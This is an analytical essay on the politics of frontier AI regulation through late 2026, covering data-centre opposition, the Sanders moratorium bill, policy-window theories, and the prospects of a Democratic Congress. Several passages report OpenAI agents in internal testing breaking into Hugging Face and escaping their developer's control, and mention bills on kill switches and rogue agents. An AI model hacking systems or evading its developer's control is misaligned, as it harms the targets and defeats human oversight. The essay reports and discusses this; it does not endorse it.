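The incidents also can't explain the earlier rules, because the EU, California and New York had all adopted binding duties for frontier developers before July 2026. They didn't noticeably raise public fear of losing control of AI, which was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025. They seem to have mainly affected what officials discussed afterwards. The accord explicitly mentions unintended hacking, and the channel with China and the task force's work on reporting both deal with the kind of incident that had just happened.

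Leicht doubts that incidents will lead to good safety policy. He argues that cyberattacks feel abstract to most people, and that a loss of control over AI frightening enough to make politicians act would probably already be a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach is a partial counterexample, because a model escaped its developer's control and senior officials noticed, even though it caused no disaster. But the response so far has been weak, largely as he would have expected.

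### Warnings from scientists, employees and chief executives

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit followed about five months later.

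That timing fits advocacy and the release of ChatGPT about equally well, so the content of the measures is better evidence. Biden's order singled out weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and models that evade human control. A legislator who tried ChatGPT in 2023 would have seen it write essays and make things up, and would have had little reason to think of pathogens or runaway systems. Somebody had to put those dangers on the agenda, and scientists and safety organisations had been talking about them for years. The link is direct in California, where safety groups helped promote both SB 1047 and SB 53. This supports the commenter who told Barnett that advocacy may affect what AI rules address more than whether they exist.

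In July 2026 employees in the industry published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with nearly the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported its three proposals:

- outside evaluators who work inside AI companies;
- coordination within the industry on the pace of progress;
- cooperation between countries.

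Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Axios reported that Trump had rejected guardrails on AI by 14 September. At the end of the month, however, he signed an accord that promised outside audits but set no limit on pace. Its terms were close to what two of the companies had already offered to do.

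Critics therefore often accuse the companies of asking for rules that suit them, as Vance suggested in Paris. A yearly audit costs a large company little compared with its revenue, and a single federal law could spare it from stricter state laws. Rules against openly released models would hurt the rivals of companies that keep their models private. Leicht told ChinaTalk that because Anthropic predicts dangers and promotes laws to address them, people see its warnings as part of a fight over open models. He added that this did not necessarily make the predictions wrong.

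OpenAI's move from opposing SB 1047 to supporting milder audit laws gives the charge of self-interest some support. But self-interest better explains why the rules were mild than why there were any rules at all. The industry also doesn't have a single interest, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing networks in the midterms. And a chief executive who gains from a rule can still be telling the truth about the danger.

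### How large is the opposition to data centres?

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. Data Center Watch, a research group, counts the projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
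| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Data Center Watch described the first quarter of 2026 as a structural shift rather than a temporary spike. The number of groups opposing data centers more than doubled that quarter, from 396 to 833. After that, the value of disrupted projects fell by almost half, and the number of groups had risen only to 843 by the next count. These figures come from Fortune (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026).

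The movement does not seem to have peaked, though. Heatmap Pro, a data service that also tracks local opposition, found that developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of investment in 2026 after sustained resistance, about half of it between July and September. In August it found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home; a year earlier they were roughly evenly split. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports these figures and adds that large technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The opposition has therefore disrupted the construction boom but not stopped it. Fortune reports that in Saline, Michigan, the developer of a $16 billion data centre began building it a few weeks after residents voted against it.

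State and local governments have also passed many binding rules quickly. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that more than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned or paused data centre construction, and that in July New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. In November voters supported limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

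National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* lists voters' concerns in those measures as electricity demand, building size, residents' say over projects, the terms of local incentives and the pace of approvals. Many measures apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people on the doorstep almost always brought up their utility bills and data centres. He and others also object that companies put polluting facilities in Black communities.

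None of these concerns is about frontier AI risk. Leicht thinks some people project a wider unease about technology onto the buildings. That may be true, but he also points out that Amazon's warehouses met resistance. Some critics say national environmental funders are behind the movement, but it has groups in 49 states and large majorities in polls, so their funding can hardly be the main explanation.

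The wave of opposition came too late to have caused Biden's order, the Bletchley summit or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It better explains which bills advance in Congress now. In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. No frontier safety bill appears to have reached a floor vote in either chamber.

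### The moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders tried to connect data centers with AI safety. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reported that he cited jobs and children's development when he first called for a national moratorium on data centers in December 2025. When he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium bill in March 2026, his office described it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

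The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows that warnings about catastrophe had reached lawmakers. Its findings quote the 2023 letter that called for a pause, Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and remarks by Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in favour of slowing down if others did too. The findings also include predictions of mass unemployment and a complaint about the electricity that one data centre in Louisiana will use.

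The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to check among other things that they do not threaten "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of nearby communities.

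Congress would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. American companies could not export chips to other countries for use in AI data centres until those countries had comparable laws.

The first condition is stricter than any frontier AI law now in force in the United States, because a company would need permission to release a product. But it applies to products "before those products are released", and a company can use a powerful model internally without releasing it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside the company, so an approval rule might not have covered them. Developers could also keep training models in existing data centres.

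The long list of conditions helps build a coalition but makes the moratorium hard to lift. If Congress required AI models to be tested for whether they help with biological weapons but did nothing about union jobs, construction would still have to wait. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance and that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. The Democratic senator John Fetterman said he refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China". But after the midterms, Hawley also called for a moratorium on data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

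### Does the movement help safety rules or displace them?

The best evidence that concern about other AI harms helps frontier regulation is indirect. In 2025 the Senate refused to block state AI laws, mostly for reasons unrelated to frontier risk. If it had blocked them, California might not have been able to enforce SB 53, and New York and Illinois might never have passed their own laws. Concern about other harms therefore protected the states' freedom to regulate frontier models, although few senators seem to have intended this.

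Politicians can also act on more than one worry. Hawley wants both a data centre moratorium and compulsory testing of advanced models. Six months after the moratorium bill, Sanders introduced his ban on superintelligence, which addresses loss of control much more directly. No frontier safety bill is known to have failed because legislators preferred to work on electricity prices.

The case for displacement rests mostly on predictions. Leicht argues that opponents of AI want different pauses. He expects that if unemployment reached 10%, voters would demand limits on the use of AI at work, and that companies could respond by keeping their best models for internal use and continuing to improve them. Those limits might satisfy voters while the risk of losing control of a model grew. Limits on data centre construction have a similar weakness, because companies can build in Australia or elsewhere.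 National Law Review notes that scarce new capacity makes existing data centres more valuable, which benefits whoever already has them. The export ban in Sanders's bill would make moving abroad harder, which a town's ban on construction can't do.

Fewer data centres could still slow frontier development, since training the largest models takes enormous computing power. But a slowdown would not give outsiders access to models or make companies report incidents. It would also affect a hospital's scheduling software as much as a model that could help design a pathogen.

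Companies may also be able to meet many of the local demands without changing their models. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, suggested paying every household in a willing town $20,000 a year for ten years. Leicht agreed that money could probably end much of the resistance in individual towns, though he doubted it would work on state or federal politicians. Meta has already signed a power agreement in Louisiana that the utility says will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years, according to Tom's Hardware. If such deals become common, the movement could win most of what it asked for on electricity prices and have little left to bargain with on safety.

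## Is there a window of opportunity for safety policy, and how should it be used?

From January 2027, six months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Democrats who want binding rules for frontier developers will run committees in both chambers of Congress. Many advocates see this as a policy window, a limited period in which a proposal that was politically impossible can become law. They disagree about how long it will last and how to use it. Political scientists have studied such periods for decades, and their theories have rather different implications for AI.

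### What opens and closes a window

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on interviews with officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly independently. A crisis or a worrying statistic draws attention to a problem. Specialists spend years refining proposals that nobody has asked for. Politics changes with elections and the public mood. A window opens when a new problem or a political change gives a proposal a chance of being adopted, but a law usually passes only if somebody brings all three together before attention moves elsewhere. There is rarely time to draft a good proposal after the window has opened.

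The FRONTIER Act fits this account well. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, ten days after the Hugging Face break-in ended. A bill with detailed rules on audits and emergency orders takes longer than that to write, so most of it was presumably ready. By December there was a recognised problem and a new majority, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which core ideas should go into a final law. Kingdon's theory would predict a real chance of legislation, which Congress could waste by failing to agree on a proposal.

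Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. His 1972 article on environmental politics described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. Experts know about a problem before the public does. Then an alarming event makes people notice the problem, and they are confident that society can solve it. They discover what a solution would cost, lose interest, and turn to something newer. Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle when few people suffer directly from it, when many benefit from whatever causes it, and when it stops being exciting.

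AI seemed to follow Downs's cycle until 2025, with alarm in 2023 and then complaints about the cost of rules in California and Paris. But attention then returned, and the share of Americans who told Navigator that AI should be a top priority tripled in the ten months to October 2026. Concern about jobs and electricity bills won't fade easily because they affect so many people, whereas hardly anyone has yet suffered from a loss of control over AI. On Downs's theory, interest in AI could therefore last while interest in frontier AI risk fades. He also observed that agencies founded during a period of alarm usually outlive it, as Britain's AI testing institute has.

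Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm, or reveal the possibility of it, and that the public and officials learn about at the same time. He found that their effect depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use them. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, after years of deadlock, following the grounding of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* in March 1989. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also got enormous attention, but supporters and opponents of nuclear power drew opposite lessons from it.

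The Hugging Face breach produced no images as striking as the oil-covered birds of the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but it attracted Congress's attention. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that members of both parties were floating proposals amid concern that developers were losing control of their models. Birkland's work suggests that a law could follow, because safety groups are well organised and the evidence comes partly from the companies themselves. If Congress took as long as it did after that spill, about 17 months, the law would arrive in December 2027.

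### Did advocates try too much in 2023?

In December 2024, after SB 1047 had been vetoed and shortly before Trump took office, Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that ChatGPT had opened a policy window too small for the measures safety advocates pursued.

His main objection was that advocates had asked for rules on dangers that did not exist yet. To justify strict rules early, they had to describe vividly what could go wrong. Policy groups hedged their claims carefully, but short meetings and press coverage left out the hedges. Some officials came to believe that AI-designed pathogens were an immediate threat, and when later evidence suggested that current models added little risk, the advocates lost credibility. It is also hard to win support for rules on future dangers because companies notice the paperwork at once, while nobody's life gets visibly better.

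Leicht also thought the early campaigns had united the opposition. Critics of SB 1047, from open-source academics to smaller companies, had found each other and learned which attacks worked. In Europe, advocates who wanted duties for general-purpose models had to defend the whole AI Act, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. He would have put more effort into the AI safety institutes, which provoked much less resistance and could have built the expertise and credibility to recommend rules later.

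His argument assumes that risks grow fairly smoothly, with medium-sized accidents before any catastrophe. He acknowledged that he would be wrong if danger arrived in a sudden jump, because waiting for it to become tangible would then mean waiting too long. He added that people who believed 2023 was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

The condition has not been met so far. The incidents of 2026 were the kind of warning he expected, and nobody is known to have died in them. He was also right about the opposition, which soon had a super PAC and helped weaken New York's law. But he seems to have underrated how much a failed bill can help a later one pass. SB 1047's author and some of its backers returned a year later with SB 53, which became the template for New York and Illinois. Kingdon calls this "softening up", meaning that a proposal often has to fail once or twice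 before legislators get used to it.

The case for building institutions first looks weaker in the United States than it did in 2024. The American testing centre survived the change of president, but by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and published nothing. The EU's legal duties, whose reach Leicht considered doubtful, survived a hostile year and can now be enforced. Institutions are easier to create than laws, but an unsympathetic government can weaken them more easily. Leicht partly anticipated this, since he wanted advocates to secure the institutes' funding and establish them in law.

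### His forecast of a second window

*The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, January 2026) predicted deadlock in Congress until the midterms, then a brief window of opportunity, then chaos once the presidential primaries began in late 2027. Leicht also expected Alex Bores to lose. He was right about Bores and about the deadlock.

He expected a window because he thought lawmakers would no longer be content to do nothing. A party can gain more before an election by campaigning on an issue than by settling it, but afterwards members of both parties would want their names on a law. He thought the law would probably combine many measures, such as pre-emption, child safety and a federal version of SB 53, and that Trump would sign it because vetoing a rare consensus would hurt Vice President Vance's chances in 2028. Once candidates started competing for their parties' nominations, they would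 again prefer arguing over the issue to compromising on it.

Leicht feared that the resulting law would trade broad pre-emption for narrow rules on whatever had recently been in the news. He advised building frontier policy into popular causes, so that negotiators could not easily remove it. For instance, a child safety law could require tests for deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) rather than age checks. Developers would also learn something about more dangerous models from those tests.

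Three months later, in *Seductive Salience*, Leicht (2026) was much warier of popular causes. He argued that once an aspect of AI gets a lot of public attention, politicians use it to make points they already wanted to make, as Sanders does to attack corporations and Hawley does to attack big tech. Whether a bill passes then depends more on how people feel about prices or the president than on whether it would work. Public anger is effective at blocking proposals, as it was with the moratorium on state laws, because people who agree on nothing else can vote no together. But he thought frontier safety needed more precision than public anger provides.

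Outages in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN gave some support to the idea that an event can change the politics of AI without involving AI. Officials concluded that the outages were not a cyberattack, but Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reported that they had increased concern about AI and cyberattacks.

One essay recommends tying frontier rules to popular issues, while the other recommends keeping the rules away from public attention. The two recommendations can be reconciled if advocates write the popular version of the rules themselves before politicians take up the issue. That advice was plausible in April, but by December many politicians had already chosen their positions.

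### Shape the rules, or warn about extinction?

In 2023, Barnett advised working to improve rules that would come anyway. This strategy probably has the best record of any. For example, the EU's duties for the most powerful models were added to a law already in progress. The drawback, as Leicht described, was that safety advocates became associated with an unpopular law.

There is plenty of similar work to do in Washington. California's definition of a safety incident may miss an AI agent that breaks into a company without hurting anyone. A policy framework by Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, would cover losses of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. Small differences in wording like this could decide whether the government hears about another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

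Supporting rules that are already popular can also mean leaving out frontier risk. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the White House's March framework. In that framework, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Congress could do all five without anyone testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

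ControlAI, a campaign group founded in London, briefs legislators in person about the risk of human extinction from AI and asks them to support binding rules publicly. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had done so. Short messages about extinction do badly with the public, but legislators in a meeting have time to ask questions, so the results of the message experiments may not apply to these briefings.

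The method clearly persuades individuals, but it has not produced a law. Despite public support, the British government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill by the following September. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a figure of 89% of Britons in favour of an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers. Because ministers control most of Parliament's time, a hundred sympathetic members can achieve little without them. Briefings might do more in Congress, where members write their own bills and committee chairs decide which ones to take up.

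*The current bottleneck is political will*, written by the head of a think tank, argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 model has opened a brief window of attention, but that policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks. The author admits to having "skin in this game", since the think tank does this sort of work. However, the AI bills that have advanced furthest in Congress are about electricity and chips, which is consistent with the paper's claim about policymakers.

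### Build a movement, or stay out of the news?

Other advocates think legislators will not act without pressure from voters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may get what it wants only by broadening its base. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests going to town halls, unions and churches, and working with movements whose goals might converge with AI safety's, such as No Kings.

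An alliance with No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, could bring large crowds, but it would also give Republican voters a partisan reason to oppose AI safety. Alliances with unions and churches carry less of that risk. In September 2025, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* opposed building a movement at all, warning that the field was starting something it could not control.

According to AP, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least a million dollars. It modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a halt would give Congress time to write good laws.

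The nuclear freeze campaign is an instructive model because it may have made a more modest agreement easier to reach, even though its own demand failed. It drew about a million people to a demonstration in New York in June 1982, and the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution the next year. The Senate rejected the resolution, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 states in 1984. Some historians nevertheless credit the movement with pushing him towards arms talks.

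Something similar could happen with AI if companies came to see audits as the alternative to a halt. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* calls both near-zero federal regulation and a draconian pause politically unsustainable, which leaves a wide range of policies between them. Leicht accepts part of this logic, since he thinks the prospect of populist rules should persuade the industry to compromise early. But companies will only respond to that threat if they believe it, so the quiet negotiators he favors may depend on the movement he advised against.

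Low-profile work across party lines has also had successes. Illinois's House passed its audit requirement by 110 votes to none, and few Americans have heard of it. The same approach failed in Utah. Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill unanimously cleared a state House committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but it died in the state Senate after the White House objected. Because the bill had drawn little public attention, Utah's senators could drop it at almost no political risk.

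In June, Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote in a primary against a sitting state senator. That doesn't show that voters cared about his AI bill, but opposing the White House on it evidently didn't keep him from winning.

Keeping an issue out of the news also raises a democratic objection, because it delays the public's say. Leicht says this troubles him, but he argues that elected representatives should get a chance to work out a solution, which voters can then judge at the next presidential election. His argument is less convincing because most voters have already told pollsters that they want stricter rules.

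### Prepare now and regulate later

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments should mostly prepare to regulate. They start from five assumptions:

- AI that transforms society is a real possibility within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible rules.
- Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
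- It will eventually need some governance, because it has military uses.
- Competent institutions take a long time to build.

If all five hold, a strict law passed today is likely to regulate the wrong thing, but a government that waits for certainty will have no staff or legal powers when it needs them. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend that governments protect whistleblowers, let officials update legal definitions quickly, build the capacity to test models before release, and have developers report on their models. They also recommend that governments share information with allies and set voluntary standards against the theft of model weights. They say that these measures would burden companies very little and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

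The idea should appeal to people who disagree about the danger, but it is less neutral than it sounds, because industry groups have fought similar reporting duties. Capacity is also no use if nobody has to act on the findings. Britain's testing institute is probably the best in the world, but it cannot stop a release. The approach would be stronger with a rule, agreed in advance, about which test results would oblige the government to act.

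*Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, by Whittlestone, gives advice for periods like 2025, when many governments lost interest in AI safety. She recommends making better arguments to officials and the public, finding policies that also serve a government's other goals, and preparing proposals for when interest returns. A government that cares about growth might fund AI for vaccine development, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. One that cares about security might test models or plan for cyberattacks on power and water systems. Whittlestone insists that the other benefit must be real, because presenting a safety policy as something else would destroy trust.

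This has held up well. Both the British and American testing bodies continued under governments that disliked the word "safety", because cyberattacks and weapons matter to any government. But such policies tend to be advisory, like the safety parts of Trump's action plan. When interest returned in the summer of 2026, having drafts ready was what mattered, and several members of Congress had them.

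### What a Democratic Congress can do under Trump

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The table compares those numbers with the votes a bill needs, assuming that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
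| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 or slightly fewer |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Winning four Republican senators' votes for a moderate bill seems quite feasible. Hawley already has his own testing bill, and John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which the Senate blocked in September. Winning eleven would be much harder. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a spending bill or the annual defence bill, which are politically difficult for a president to veto.

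Before the midterms, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella). Afterward, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" (MeriTalk, *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*). But he has also signed an accord that promises audits and talked about guardrails with China. Sanders told NPR that Trump might be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). A law that made the accord's four promises binding would probably be the hardest for him to reject.

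Investigations don't need Trump's signature or Republican votes. In October, Democrats on House committees asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). From January they can back such requests with subpoenas and make executives testify under oath. This could give outsiders much more information about what happens inside the companies than any American law now does, though it would not set a safety standard.

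Few of the bills are ready to pass. All of them lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the most complete, but Trahan's rewrite still lacks a published text and her Republican co-author's support.
- **The AI Kill Switch Act** has a Republican partner in Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Bill Gates has criticised the kill switch idea, saying that AI cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and would prefer compulsory monitoring.
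- **The Stop Rogue AI Act**, by Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking AI agents and revoking their access. It is the least controversial and would also do the least about the models themselves.
- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft by Trahan, would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person.

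Forecasts for AI legislation differ. National Law Review rates children's online safety and chip export controls as the most likely to pass, and says a comprehensive law may not pass without a major AI incident. In *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, said the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate" and thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Nat Purser, who works for a group that wants compulsory audits, told AP she was more hopeful than a year earlier because the public was paying attention and states were passing laws.

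### The calendar for 2027

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | New York's RAISE Act and the first duties in Illinois's law take effect |
| 3 January | The new Congress begins |
| About 1 February | Trump's Super Intelligence Force is due to report |
| Early in the year | Fiefia plans to bring back his frontier bill in Utah |
| 2 August | The EU's duties extend to models that were on sale before August 2025 |
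| 30 September | The federal budget year ends, which forces a vote on spending |
| Late in the year | Congress normally passes the defence bill, and presidential campaigns begin |

The task force's report may matter most for federal law. If it recommends mandatory incident reporting, Republicans could vote for that without defying Trump. If it recommends only voluntary measures, Democrats will have to look for those 11 senators.

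States offer a second window that does not depend on Trump's signature. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues, and Illinois has given them a text to copy. A Democratic Congress is also unlikely to override strong state laws. At a debate in December, Fiefia said that states should handle matters such as deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That division is sensible if Congress does address catastrophic risks.

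### What could close the window

**Party capture** seems the most likely danger. In the NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari said the Democrats' top priority on the first day should be to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If that becomes the party's best-known demand, it may be hard to find four Republican senators who will support even audits. The primaries will increase this danger in both parties. Leicht expects Hawley or Florida's Ron DeSantis to run against Vance's record on AI, and left-wing Democrats to run against moderates such as Newsom.

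**Economic trouble** could help or hinder safety policy. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared Congress would slow AI down and partly because they doubted the spending on it would pay off. If shares fell much further, Trump could blame the Democrats' bills, and many legislators would hesitate to add to the industry's burdens. But Congress passed strict banking rules after the 2008 crash, when voters blamed the banks. Either way, a recession would take up much of the time Congress needs for a frontier bill.

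Competition with China remains Trump's main argument against regulation. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," he told technology executives in September. A security scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia has since strengthened the case for export controls in both parties. Those controls may be worthwhile, but they also let members of Congress say they have acted on AI without requiring anything of American developers.

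**AI progress** could outpace the law. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the length of task that models can handle would double almost three times between a bill's introduction in January and its signing the following winter. Fiefia made a similar point when he called a proposed three-year freeze on state laws "a lifetime in AI". At METR's rate, three years is more than eight doublings. A bill that let an agency update its definitions would stay relevant longer than one with a fixed threshold, though Congress may be reluctant to give this administration that power. Leicht said in 2024 that he would be wrong if the next jump in capability was large enough to cause a disaster without a warning first. The same would be true of anyone who waits for a better moment in 2027.
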